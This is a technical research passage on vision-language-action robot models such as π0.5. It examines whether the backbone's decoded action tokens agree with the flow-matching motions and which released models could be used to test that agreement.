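No published study seems to have measured how closely the decoded tokens agree with the flow-matching output. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Enabling VLA Action Self-Verification via VLM Token Probability Bucketing*. They trained π0.5 with both losses, had the action expert generate 16 chunks, and converted each chunk into FAST-based tokens. The robot then executed the chunk whose tokens had the highest average log-probability.

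This raised success on LIBERO from 96.5% to 98.4%, and on four real-robot tasks from 65.6% to 77.6%. In another model, trained without the token loss, picking one of 16 chunks at random was no better than generating a single one. The token probabilities therefore help identify good motions among those the action expert proposes. But this ranking can be useful even if the backbone's most probable motion is far from all 16 chunks.

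Selection also makes the token probabilities part of the robot's control again. An analyst could attribute the difference in log-probability between two candidate chunks to learn why the robot executed one instead of the other. This wouldn't explain how the action expert produced either chunk.

Success rates are more indirect evidence. Jawaid, Swerdlow and Xiang (*NAT*, 2026) used the same pretrained backbones to control robots either through tokens or through an insulated action expert. The table gives average success rates, in percent, on four simulated benchmarks. NAT is their own learned tokenizer.

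| Tokens used in training | Acting through tokens | Acting through flow matching |
|---|---|---|
| FAST+ | 37.4 | 71.4 |
| NAT | 61.4 | 73.6 |

With FAST+, success nearly doubled from one route to the other, so the two must often have produced different motions. But the flow-matching runs had an extra training stage and different learning rates, so this isn't a comparison of two outputs from one finished model. NAT's two routes had similar success rates on LIBERO, 90.8% and 89.2%, but that doesn't prove they produced the same motions, because a robot can often complete a task by more than one path.

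### Which released models could be tested

The π0.5 release includes no ready-made way to output action tokens. Physical Intelligence's repository supports only flow matching for this model, and Hugging Face's *π₀.₅ (Pi05)* notes that the original release left out action tokenization. The backbone may still predict useful action tokens, since it learned to in training. To test this, a researcher would have to rebuild the input format and the decoding step, then check the predictions against recorded motions.

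The version adapted to DROID is a better candidate than the LIBERO version. Physical Intelligence lists it as trained with knowledge insulation, so the token loss should have continued during adaptation. The public training code uses only the flow-matching loss. A model adapted to LIBERO with that code would no longer be trained to predict tokens, and its token output could stop matching its motions.

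The FineART model looks more convenient. Choghari and colleagues added the missing parts to π0.5, so it outputs a subtask, FAST tokens and a continuous chunk. They said they would release the weights and training code. They also trained versions with and without blocked gradients. Running the agreement test on both would show whether blocking gradients makes the tokens a better or worse guide to what the robot does.
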